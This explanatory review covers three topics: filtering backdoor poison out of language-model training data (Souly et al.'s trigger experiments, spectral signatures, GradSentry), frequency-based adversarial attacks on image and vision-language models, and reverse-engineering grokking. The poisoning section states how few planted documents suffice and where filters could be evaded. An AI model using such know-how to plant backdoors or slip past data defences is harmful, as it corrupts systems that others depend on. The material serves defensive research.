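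Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80 per cent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The model with 600 million weights was normally trained on 12 billion tokens, so ε was 0.0035 per cent. The model with 13 billion weights was trained on 260 billion tokens, so ε was 0.00016 per cent. If ordinary documents are as long as the planted ones, the larger model's training data had 250 planted documents among 155 million.

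A method that relies on the top singular vectors fails when the poisoned fraction is this small. At 5 per cent poison, the separation lemma requires the clean and poisoned averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart. The required distance rises to about 410 standard deviations for the smaller of these two models and 1,900 for the larger. If the number of planted documents is fixed, this distance grows with the square root of the dataset's size.

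The lemma's condition is stricter than the method needs in practice, but calculating the variance directly leads to the same conclusion. If the poison again lies 12 standard deviations from the clean average, 250 documents among 155 million raise the variance along its direction from 1 to only 1.0002. In a representation of 4,096 numbers, chance would produce a direction with a measured variance of about 1.01. The poison's direction would not stand out from thousands of others, and taking the top 50 would not recover it.

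However, a filter does not have to catch every planted document. In these experiments, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, so removing 150 of the 250 would probably have been enough to stop it, though an attacker who expects a filter can plant more.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number holds for models above 13 billion weights or for behaviours more harmful than writing gibberish. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 corrective examples reduced the success rate of the language-switch backdoor to below 30 per cent, although these examples targeted that specific behaviour. The pattern also does not hold for every kind of poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose success depends on the percentage of poisoned data, and which survived 11 data-level defences, including spectral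 signatures and SPECTRE.

### Scoring each example by its gradient

If poisoned examples are too rare to shape the spectrum of the whole dataset, a defender can take a spectrum of each example instead. Zhao and colleagues' GradSentry does this with gradients. It developed out of GraCeFul, in which Wu and colleagues keep only the low frequencies of each example's gradient, sort the examples into two clusters and discard the smaller one. GraCeFul therefore removes data even when none of it is poisoned, and if most of the data is poisoned, it discards the clean cluster.

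GradSentry works as follows:

1. Run one training example through the model before fine-tuning, and compute the gradient for the output layer, the matrix that turns the last representation into a score for each token in the vocabulary.
2. Keep only the first eighth of the gradient's rows and the first eighth of its columns, to save computation.
3. Find the k largest singular values, σ₁ to σₖ, with k = 16.
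4. Divide each by their sum, which gives shares p₁ to pₖ that add up to 1.
5. Compute the normalised spectral entropy of these shares.
6. Score every example in this way and remove those above a threshold.

The formula for the entropy is:

H̄ = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

H̄ is 0 when only one of the k singular values is nonzero and 1 when all k are equal. With k = 4, if an example's gradient has singular values of 17, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and H̄ is 0.42. If the singular values are 8, 6, 4 and 2, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and H̄ is 0.92. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the first example and remove the second. Multiplying every singular value by the same positive factor leaves H̄ unchanged, so an attacker cannot evade the filter simply by making the gradient weaker.

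GradSentry sets the threshold from the distribution of scores, so the defender doesn't have to guess ε. It draws a smooth curve through the distribution. If the curve has one peak at low entropy and another at high entropy, the threshold is at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, the threshold is 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry mainly on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets, each with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned. Three attacks inserted words or sentences as triggers, and a fourth rewrote the whole prompt in the style of the Bible. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50 to 99.5 per cent of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and the attacks' success rate fell to zero.

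On three of the datasets, at least 94 per cent of the examples it removed were poisoned. On the fourth, WebQA, more than 40 per cent of the removed examples were clean, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 70 to 73 per cent. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on ordinary WebQA questions barely fell.

The older filters protected the model almost as well at this poison rate. CUBE, which clusters representations, also reduced attack success to zero everywhere, but it discarded many more clean examples. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poison on WebQA, between 35 and 39 examples, but the backdoor still failed. Two defences that do not filter training data did worse. ONION, which deletes odd words from prompts, failed to stop many attacks, and CleanGen, which intervenes while the model generates text, reduced accuracy a lot.

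GradSentry outperforms CUBE and GraCeFul when most of the data is poisoned or none of it is. Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned fraction from 1 to 90 per cent, and GradSentry's recall stayed at 100 per cent. With more than half the data poisoned, its average F1 was 98.8 per cent, while CUBE and GraCeFul scored 50 per cent or less. On datasets with no poison, GradSentry kept 97 per cent of the examples on average, compared with 79 per cent for GraCeFul and 73 per cent for CUBE.

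The reason poisoned examples score higher is less certain. Zhao and colleagues argue that learning a trigger spreads the gradient over more directions, but response length could explain part of the difference. The gradient for the output layer is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token. If the training loss covers only the response, as is common, a response of T tokens gives at most T nonzero singular values, and a four-token answer cannot score above 0.5. Every attack in the tests lengthened the answer by adding the same misleading sentence. A fairer test would include poisoned responses of the same length as clean ones.

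The same caution applies to GradSentry's resistance to informed attackers. Zhao and colleagues tried diluting the suspicious gradient with ordinary text, and the method still caught every example, but this attack left the misleading sentence in place. They did not test an attack that directly minimises the entropy score.

Very small poison fractions also remain untested. The lowest rate tested, 1 per cent, is 34 to 50 examples in these datasets. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number for fine-tuning, but 50 examples in a set of 100,000 would be only 0.05 per cent. Each example's score would not change, but so few examples would not produce a second peak in the scores, and the method would fall back on a threshold of 0.7. A fixed threshold will suit some models better than others, because the best value ranges from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia.

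Zhao and colleagues make no claim about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which Souly and colleagues planted their 250 documents. Clean web documents may also have high entropy, because they are much longer than answers to trivia questions.

### Access, cost and scale

Both methods need the training data, so someone who has only the finished model can't use them. Spectral signatures require the same access here as with images, except that they don't need class labels. In the code study, testing 252 combinations of attack and setting took 1,260 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or five hours per combination. The largest model was Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion weights.

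GradSentry needs a model's weights to compute gradients, but the defender can run it before any fine-tuning. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion weights, so a million short examples would take 6 to 14 hours on one chip. Zhao and colleagues measured its filtering on Llama-2-7B and checked the entropy pattern on six other models, the largest being GLM-4-9B, with 9 billion weights.

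## Testing which image frequencies a model relies on and how that bears on robustness

An image model trained on clean data can fail when its inputs change, whether because of fog or because an attacker has altered a picture too slightly for people to notice. To work out which changes a model can handle, researchers use the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves from coarse to fine. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns classifiers that are very small by today's standards, so it is best read as history. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 cover models that process both images and text.

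An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. A common corruption is an accidental change such as noise, blur, fog or low contrast. The usual tests for corruptions, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply up to 19 kinds of corruption, at five levels of severity, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ImageNet is a much larger collection than CIFAR-10, with photographs in 1,000 classes.

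Frequency bias is a model's tendency to rely on some image frequencies more than others. It is easy to confuse with spectral bias, which *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (Basile, Karantzas and colleagues, 2023) describes as the tendency of networks to learn the low frequencies of their target function before the high ones. These are frequencies of the function that maps images to answers, not of the images themselves, and a low frequency means that the function varies slowly.

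A classifier can rely on high image frequencies and still compute a simple function of them. Suppose a classifier for rows of four pixels adds the first and third pixels and subtracts the second and fourth. It gives 8 for the row 9, 5, 9, 5 and 0 for any uniform row. It responds only to the highest frequency the row can hold, but its output rises linearly with the strength of that frequency, and a linear function is about the simplest function a network can learn. Conversely, a classifier that changed its answer with every tiny increase in average brightness would be a rapidly varying function of the lowest image frequency.

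### Adding one wave at a time

The most direct test of frequency bias is the Fourier heat map, which Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used to compare training methods. It works as follows:

1. Choose one frequency and build a pure wave, U, whose squared values add up to 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed size v and, at random, by +1 or −1. Add it to a test image, treating each colour channel separately.
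3. Check whether the model still classifies the image correctly, and repeat with many images to get an error rate.
4. Do the same for every other frequency.
5. Plot the error rates on a square map with the lowest frequency at the centre and the highest at the edges.

Every wave has the same total size, so differences across the map reflect the model's sensitivity to frequency, not the strength of the disturbance. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set v to 4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A colour channel has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the typical change to a pixel is 4/√1,024, or 0.125, which is easily visible, unlike most adversarial changes.

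Yin and colleagues compared a network with standard training to two others. One was trained on images with random noise added to every pixel. The other went through adversarial training, in which the training program keeps generating adversarial examples and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. A second test, with random noise confined to a band of frequencies, showed the same pattern. For noise in the narrowest low-frequency band, the standard network had less than half the error rate of either of the others.

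With v at 24, some single waves cut a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76 per cent to below 10 per cent, although people could still recognise the pictures. These waves do not depend on the picture, so an attacker who knew one could use it without seeing the model's weights.

Ordinary training does little to stop a network from using fine detail, because that detail helps predict the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was still above 30 per cent when the pictures were reduced to blobs of colour, and above 50 per cent when they contained only high frequencies and looked almost empty to people.

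### Measuring frequency bias from gradients

A heat map requires a separate test for every wave. With access to the weights, an analyst can measure sensitivity to all frequencies at once by taking the Fourier transform of a gradient. This gradient, which many papers call the Jacobian, shows how a small change to each pixel, rather than to each weight, would affect the model's error. It has the same shape as the image, so its Fourier transform covers the same frequencies.

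Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, reduce that transform to a single number, the Jacobian frequency bias. If M₁ to M_l are the strengths of the gradient's frequencies from lowest to highest, the formula is:

B_low = M₁^α₁ × M₂^α₂ × … × M_l^α_l

The exponents fall in equal steps from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest, so strong low frequencies raise the score and strong high frequencies lower it. With five frequencies, the exponents are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Strengths of 16, 4, 3, 1 and 2 then give 16 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 16. The same strengths in reverse order give 0.0625, and five equal strengths give 1. Since the exponents add up to zero, doubling the whole gradient doesn't change the score. For a two-dimensional image, Chan and colleagues compute this product along every row and column of the transform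 and add up the results. The product is fragile because a single near-zero strength at the highest frequency can make the score enormous.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, keep the full profile of a model's sensitivity across frequencies. They justify their measure, Fourier sensitivity, with a short proof. An image x is the inverse Fourier transform of its list of wave strengths, x_f. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x_f is the pixel gradient multiplied by the adjoint (the conjugate transpose) of that inverse transform. If the transform is scaled to preserve lengths, this adjoint is the Fourier transform itself. The Fourier transform of the pixel gradient therefore shows exactly how the model's error responds to small changes in each wave in the image.

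To get a readable profile, Krishnamachari and colleagues square the size of each entry F(u, v) of the transform and group the entries into rings by their distance k from the lowest frequency:

P_k = (sum of |F(u, v)|² over ring k) / (sum of |F(u, v)|² over all rings)

The profile gives each frequency ring's share of the total, leaving out the constant part and averaging over 1,000 images. If three rings have totals of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The profiles agreed with tests that added single waves to images. A standard CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive to high frequencies by this measure, and it made most errors when the added wave had a medium or high frequency.

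Neither gradient measure shows whether a model is robust. Making every gradient a hundred times smaller would leave both measures unchanged, although small disturbances would then have far less effect. The profile also depends on how waves are grouped into rings. Outer rings contain more waves than inner ones, so a network equally sensitive to every wave would have shares that rise with k across most of the range.

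### Are adversarial perturbations a high-frequency effect?

If adversarial perturbations consisted mainly of high frequencies, a defender could remove them by blurring or compressing each image. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) recount in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that defences based on blur and JPEG compression seemed to work at first, mostly in experiments on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against a standard CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they leaned towards high frequencies compared with natural images, which are dominated by low ones. When Maiya and colleagues restricted attacks to one frequency at a time on CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful against standard networks.

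Even so, removing high frequencies does not make a network robust. An attack algorithm usually looks for the easiest way to cause an error, and if that way is blocked, it can use another. The standard network's heat map showed errors at nearly every frequency, so Yin and colleagues expected that an attacker who searched the low frequencies would easily succeed. Filtering also reduces accuracy on images that have not been attacked. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all but the lowest frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 95 to 19 per cent. With a milder filter, it fell to 78 per cent.

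Chan and colleagues tested the idea by adding a term to the training objective that rewards a high B_low. This moves the network towards low frequencies without filtering its inputs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without a strong attack that refines its perturbation over many steps. "Weak" adversarial training uses examples made in a single step, and "strong" training uses examples made in several.

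| Training | Ordinary images | Under strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 0% |
| Standard + low-frequency term | 93.1% | 0% |
| Weak adversarial | 84.8% | 0.01% |
| Weak adversarial + low-frequency term | 79.9% | 46.3% |
| Strong adversarial | 79.3% | 49.6% |

A low-frequency bias alone gave no protection. Combined with weak adversarial training, it protected nearly as well as strong adversarial training, but this may have little to do with frequency. GradAlign, an existing method that also constrains the network's gradients but does not target any frequency, raised the weakly trained network to 47.0 per cent.

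Whether the high-frequency account holds also depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues found that on ImageNet and a smaller version of it, perturbations against standard networks already acted mainly through low and middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reversed the order of vulnerability, so that low-frequency attacks became more effective than high-frequency ones. On the two ImageNet datasets, it improved robustness at all frequencies and largely preserved the order.

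In a further experiment, Maiya and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum during training, then tested the networks on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 35 on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the highest quarter made almost no difference on ImageNet.

Krishnamachari and colleagues likewise found that sensitivity varied with the dataset, but in their tests ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies. Grouping waves into rings could explain some of the difference, since it gives more weight to higher frequencies. Sensitivity also varied with architecture among ImageNet models. InceptionV3 relied more on low frequencies, while a vision transformer was sensitive to both middle and high ones.

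The evidence conflicts for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a standard network was most sensitive to low frequencies, whereas Chan and colleagues describe theirs as relying heavily on high ones. The groups used different architectures and training schedules, so a finding about one network may not hold even for others trained on the same dataset.

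Krishnamachari and colleagues propose a simpler rule, that adversarial perturbations have much the same spectrum as the target model's Fourier sensitivity. When they trained a network to rely on middle frequencies, the perturbations against it shifted to those frequencies too. The method nearly guarantees this result, however, because common attacks follow the same gradient used to compute Fourier sensitivity.

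Basile and colleagues offer more independent evidence. For each image, they trained a mask that weakens or removes as many frequencies as possible while the network still gives the right answer. They then trained a second mask on the adversarial version of the image, preserving the network's wrong answer. If attacks exploit the frequencies a network relies on, the two masks should be similar.

On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the masks was 0.49, where 1 means the same pattern. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears, because masks without negative entries cannot score below zero. The score also varied widely from image to image. A measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave correlations of 0.6 or more, with a 1 per cent probability of arising by chance, so the masks do seem to be related, though loosely.

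The high-frequency account is roughly right for standard CIFAR-10 networks, which supplied much of the early evidence, and wrong as a general rule.

### Gains at some frequencies and losses at others

Frequency bias has a clearer practical use in predicting how a training method will affect robustness to common corruptions. Random noise changes high frequencies much more, relative to what natural images contain, than fog or low contrast does. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail should therefore cope better with noise and worse with fog. Yin and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10-C, where each figure is the accuracy averaged over five levels of severity:

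| Test images | Standard training | Training with noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by 6 points but cut accuracy on low-contrast images by 25 points. The average would therefore badly mislead someone choosing a model for foggy roads, where images have low contrast.

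The choice of average also matters. Many papers report the mean corruption error, which divides a network's error rate on each corruption by that of a reference network before averaging. By this measure, adversarial training was 8 per cent worse than standard training, although its average accuracy was 4 points higher. For example, it raised the error on brightened pictures from 5 to 13 per cent, which is a modest loss in points but more than doubles the error rate.

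These comparisons do not prove that frequency bias causes the trade-off, because the training methods differ in many other ways. Chan and colleagues came closer to proof by adding their frequency term to the same weak adversarial training and then reversing the term's sign. Moving the network towards low frequencies raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures from 69 to 77 per cent and lowered it on foggy ones from 63 to 57 per cent. Moving it towards high frequencies lowered accuracy on noisy pictures to 63 per cent and raised it on foggy ones to 67 per cent. These last two changes are no larger than the margins of error, but they are in the direction expected from the theory.

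The accuracy losses can be much larger on bigger images. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on fairly mild corruptions. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy images from 45 to 14 per cent and on low-contrast images from 41 to 19 per cent.

Frequency does not fully explain robustness to fog, though. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the change that fog causes, and trained a network on pictures with this "fog noise". The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves but worse at handling real fog. In the thickest fog, its accuracy was 46 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the standard network. One possible reason is that low frequencies carry most of a picture's content, so a network can't ignore them the way it can ignore fine detail. Another is that the noise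 matches the average strength of each wave in fog but not how the waves line up, so it lacks the structure of real fog.

Maiya and colleagues present their results as contradicting this finding. They trained networks on adversarial perturbations restricted to low frequencies, and the networks became robust to attacks at those frequencies. The two results are compatible because in both studies low-frequency training helped against disturbances like those used in training, and only Yin and colleagues tested whether the benefit extended to real fog.

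Some training methods largely avoid the trade-off. AutoAugment, the last column in the table, trains a network on a varied mix of altered pictures. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mix because the benchmark tests those, and accuracy still improved on 14 of the 15 corruptions. However, the heat map showed that the network was less robust than the standard one at some frequencies.

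Krishnamachari and colleagues instead trained networks to spread their sensitivity evenly over many frequencies. On the 25 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy from 85 to 89 per cent on unaltered images and from 45 to 60 per cent on images with fog, and it also improved accuracy on blurred images. On CIFAR-10, the same method cut accuracy on unaltered images from 95 to 88 per cent. Networks trained on those small images seem to need high frequencies, so a sensitivity profile that suits one dataset can be wrong for another.

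### Models that read images and text

Vision-language models connect an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, to a language model that answers questions about the picture. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested five open models from the Qwen and BLIP families, with 2 to 7 billion weights each. They used ten sets of pictures, half of them real photographs and half AI-generated.

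The models rated how real a picture looked, from 0 to 10, and wrote a caption for it. Vice and colleagues altered high frequencies to change the ratings and a narrow band of middle frequencies to change the captions. In both cases, they tried many small random changes and kept those that moved the model's output furthest in the desired direction. They needed access only to the model's inputs and outputs, and the changes were hard to see even under magnification.

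Most of the effects on the main model, Qwen2-VL-7B, were small. The alterations lowered its average rating of real photographs by 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on the dataset, and raised its average rating of generated pictures by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The share of real photographs it judged real fell only from 91.6 to 91.0 per cent on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, but from 89 to 72 per cent on CIFAR-10.

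The largest BLIP model was much more fragile. The share of Flickr photographs it judged real dropped from 78 to 23 per cent. But neither model was reliable to begin with. Before the images were altered, Qwen2-VL-7B judged 96 per cent of one set of generated outdoor scenes to be real.

Altering middle frequencies changed the meaning of the captions more than altering high ones. Vice and colleagues measured the change as one minus the cosine similarity between vectors for the old and new captions, which on real photographs averaged 0.17 for middle frequencies and 0.13 for high ones. They take this as support for their choice of band. However, the search optimised the middle-frequency changes to alter captions and the high-frequency changes to alter ratings, so either the band or the optimisation goal could explain the difference.

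The study also did not test unselected random changes of the same size. Choosing the most damaging of many random changes will tend to produce some effect in any frequency band. Vice and colleagues did not test low frequencies because changes there were visible. Their results show that small changes to fine and medium detail can change these models' outputs, but not which frequencies the models rely on most. A heat map covering every frequency would be a better way to find out.

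Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied defences instead. They fitted different image encoders to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, and attacked it with full access to its weights. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. CIDEr measures how closely captions match human-written ones, and higher scores are better.

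| Image encoder | Captions, no attack (CIDEr) | Captions, strongest attack (CIDEr) | Questions, no attack | Questions, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned for robustness | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarially trained on web images and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the language side too | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

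Adversarial training of the language side helped only when the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP as the encoder, it reduced the captioning score without an attack from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores on both tasks were zero under the strongest attack.

Malik and colleagues' main experiments include no frequency analysis, so they don't show whether the robust encoders rely on lower frequencies than CLIP does. The older work on classifiers suggests that they might, which could make them worse at handling fog or low contrast.

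An encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone scored 10 per cent on questions about writing in pictures, without any attack, compared with 43 per cent for CLIP. The gap was smaller on general questions, at 58 against 75 per cent. This may be because reading small print requires fine detail, which adversarially trained classifiers tend to neglect. But the encoder had also never learned from captions, which could explain the gap equally well. A larger encoder in the AdvXLCLIP series scored 42 per cent on the questions about writing, so robustness need not come at the expense of reading.

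Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to each picture before passing it to the model gave standard CLIP much of the robustness of the specially trained encoders. The benefit remained when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy versions of the picture. They acknowledge that it did not extend to attackers with full access who adapted completely to the defence. Unlike blurring, this defence does not depend on the perturbation lying in a particular frequency band, because pixel noise affects all frequencies about equally.

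### Access, cost and scale

A Fourier heat map requires only inputs, outputs and a set of labelled images, so an outsider could in principle make one for a closed model, but it would take many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 514 distinct waves, counting mirror-image waves as one, so testing each on 1,000 images takes 514,000 predictions. The ImageNet maps cover nearly 2,000 distinct waves and the whole validation set of 50,000 images, which requires about 99 million predictions. Making that many is feasible for a small classifier on one's own hardware but expensive through a paid service. Testing 16 bands of frequencies on 1,000 images would take only 16,000 queries but give a coarser map.

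Jacobian frequency bias and Fourier sensitivity require the model's weights, but they take much less computation, at one gradient per image. Using such a measure during training takes more computation. In Chan and colleagues' tests on a small version of ImageNet, the low-frequency term raised the time per training step from 0.16 to 0.60 seconds, compared with 1.34 seconds for strong adversarial training.

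Yin and colleagues made heat maps for networks with up to about 36 million weights. Krishnamachari and colleagues applied Fourier sensitivity to ready-made ImageNet classifiers, which typically have well under a billion weights. Vice and colleagues ran their searches on models with up to 7 billion weights, and a single step on a large picture took the largest of these between 7 and 11 seconds. They did not test closed models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, citing usage limits and cost.

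## Reverse-engineering a small network with the Fourier transform

The waves in the previous section ran across the pixels of an image. A Fourier transform can also run across the possible inputs of a function, if those inputs have a natural order, and describe how the output rises and falls as the input increases. Researchers have used this to work out how a small network does arithmetic. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example. It reverse-engineered a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that had learned to add.

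### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 is 1. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113. Their network took two numbers and an equals sign as input and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It had one attention layer followed by a layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on about 3,830 (30 per cent) of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

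The network had memorised the sums in its training data within about 1,400 passes through them. It still failed on other sums, and nothing seemed to change for thousands of passes. Then, after about 10,000 passes, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late shift from memorising to generalising "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that a researcher discovered it by accident, after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

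Grokking interests safety researchers because larger models also gain some abilities abruptly, and tests run shortly beforehand may give no warning. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether something inside the network improves steadily before the jump. To find out, they first had to understand how the trained network adds.

### Finding the key frequencies

The network first looks up a vector of 128 values for each number. These vectors form the rows of the embedding matrix, so each column holds one value for each number from 0 to 112 and can be treated as a signal of length 113. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of every column and combined the results into one strength per frequency.

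A signal of this length has 56 distinct frequencies besides the constant part. Only six had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies.

At a key frequency k, the embedding contains both a cosine and a sine wave, which together place each number a on a circle:

a → (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113

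Each increase of 1 rotates the point by the same angle, w. After 113 steps the point has made exactly k full turns and is back where it started, so the rotation wraps around just as addition modulo 113 does.

### Adding by rotation

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network has only the coordinates of the points, but two school identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

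sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn. The number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The first two identities give (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of the number 1. The table shows the score of every candidate at each of the three frequencies that a signal of length 7 can have:

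| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a little noise could push a neighbour's score above it. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and cancel out elsewhere.

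With 113 numbers, a single frequency is much less reliable. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five key frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

Five frequencies out of 56 may seem few, but McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a handful is enough. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies with equal weight and the modulus is n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

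m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of n = 113, the number of frequencies m must exceed 3.9 to give a 50 per cent chance of a 10 per cent lead, so four frequencies are enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found the same growth in trained networks.

### Confirming the mechanism

Circles in the embedding do not prove that the network adds by rotation, so Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence of the trigonometric identities later in the network. The matrix that turns the 512 neurons' activations into output scores had only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. The rest of the matrix had less than 0.55 per cent of the total norm.

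They then measured what the neurons send along each of these directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, the main terms were:

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

This is approximately 44.1 times the first identity. In each of the ten directions, a single term of the form cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. In 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity.

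The decisive test was to change the network and see whether it could still add. The table gives the loss, which is lower when the network assigns more probability to the right answers. Guessing equally among all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
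| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than guessing. Keeping only those directions made it do slightly better than the original network, which suggests that the discarded parts were mostly noise. Removing any single key frequency from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

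Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, gave the same results, each with three or four key frequencies. The frequencies differed between networks, so an analyst has to find them separately for each one.

### Hidden progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues turned these tests into two progress measures, which they applied to versions of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, and it shows how well the rotation procedure would do on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed. It should be high if the network is working the sums out by rotation, whereas removing a few frequencies should hardly matter if the network has memorised them.

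The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 passes, the network was replacing memorised answers with rotation, but its test results did not improve. They jumped only during cleanup, when the network discarded what it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the delay occurred because noise from the memorised solution had been drowning out the general one.

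Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights, probably drives the change. Rotation computes every sum with smaller weights than memorising needs, so once both solutions fit the training data, weight decay favours rotation. Networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation never grokked. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks, in which frequencies compete within each neuron and weight decay later removes the losing ones.

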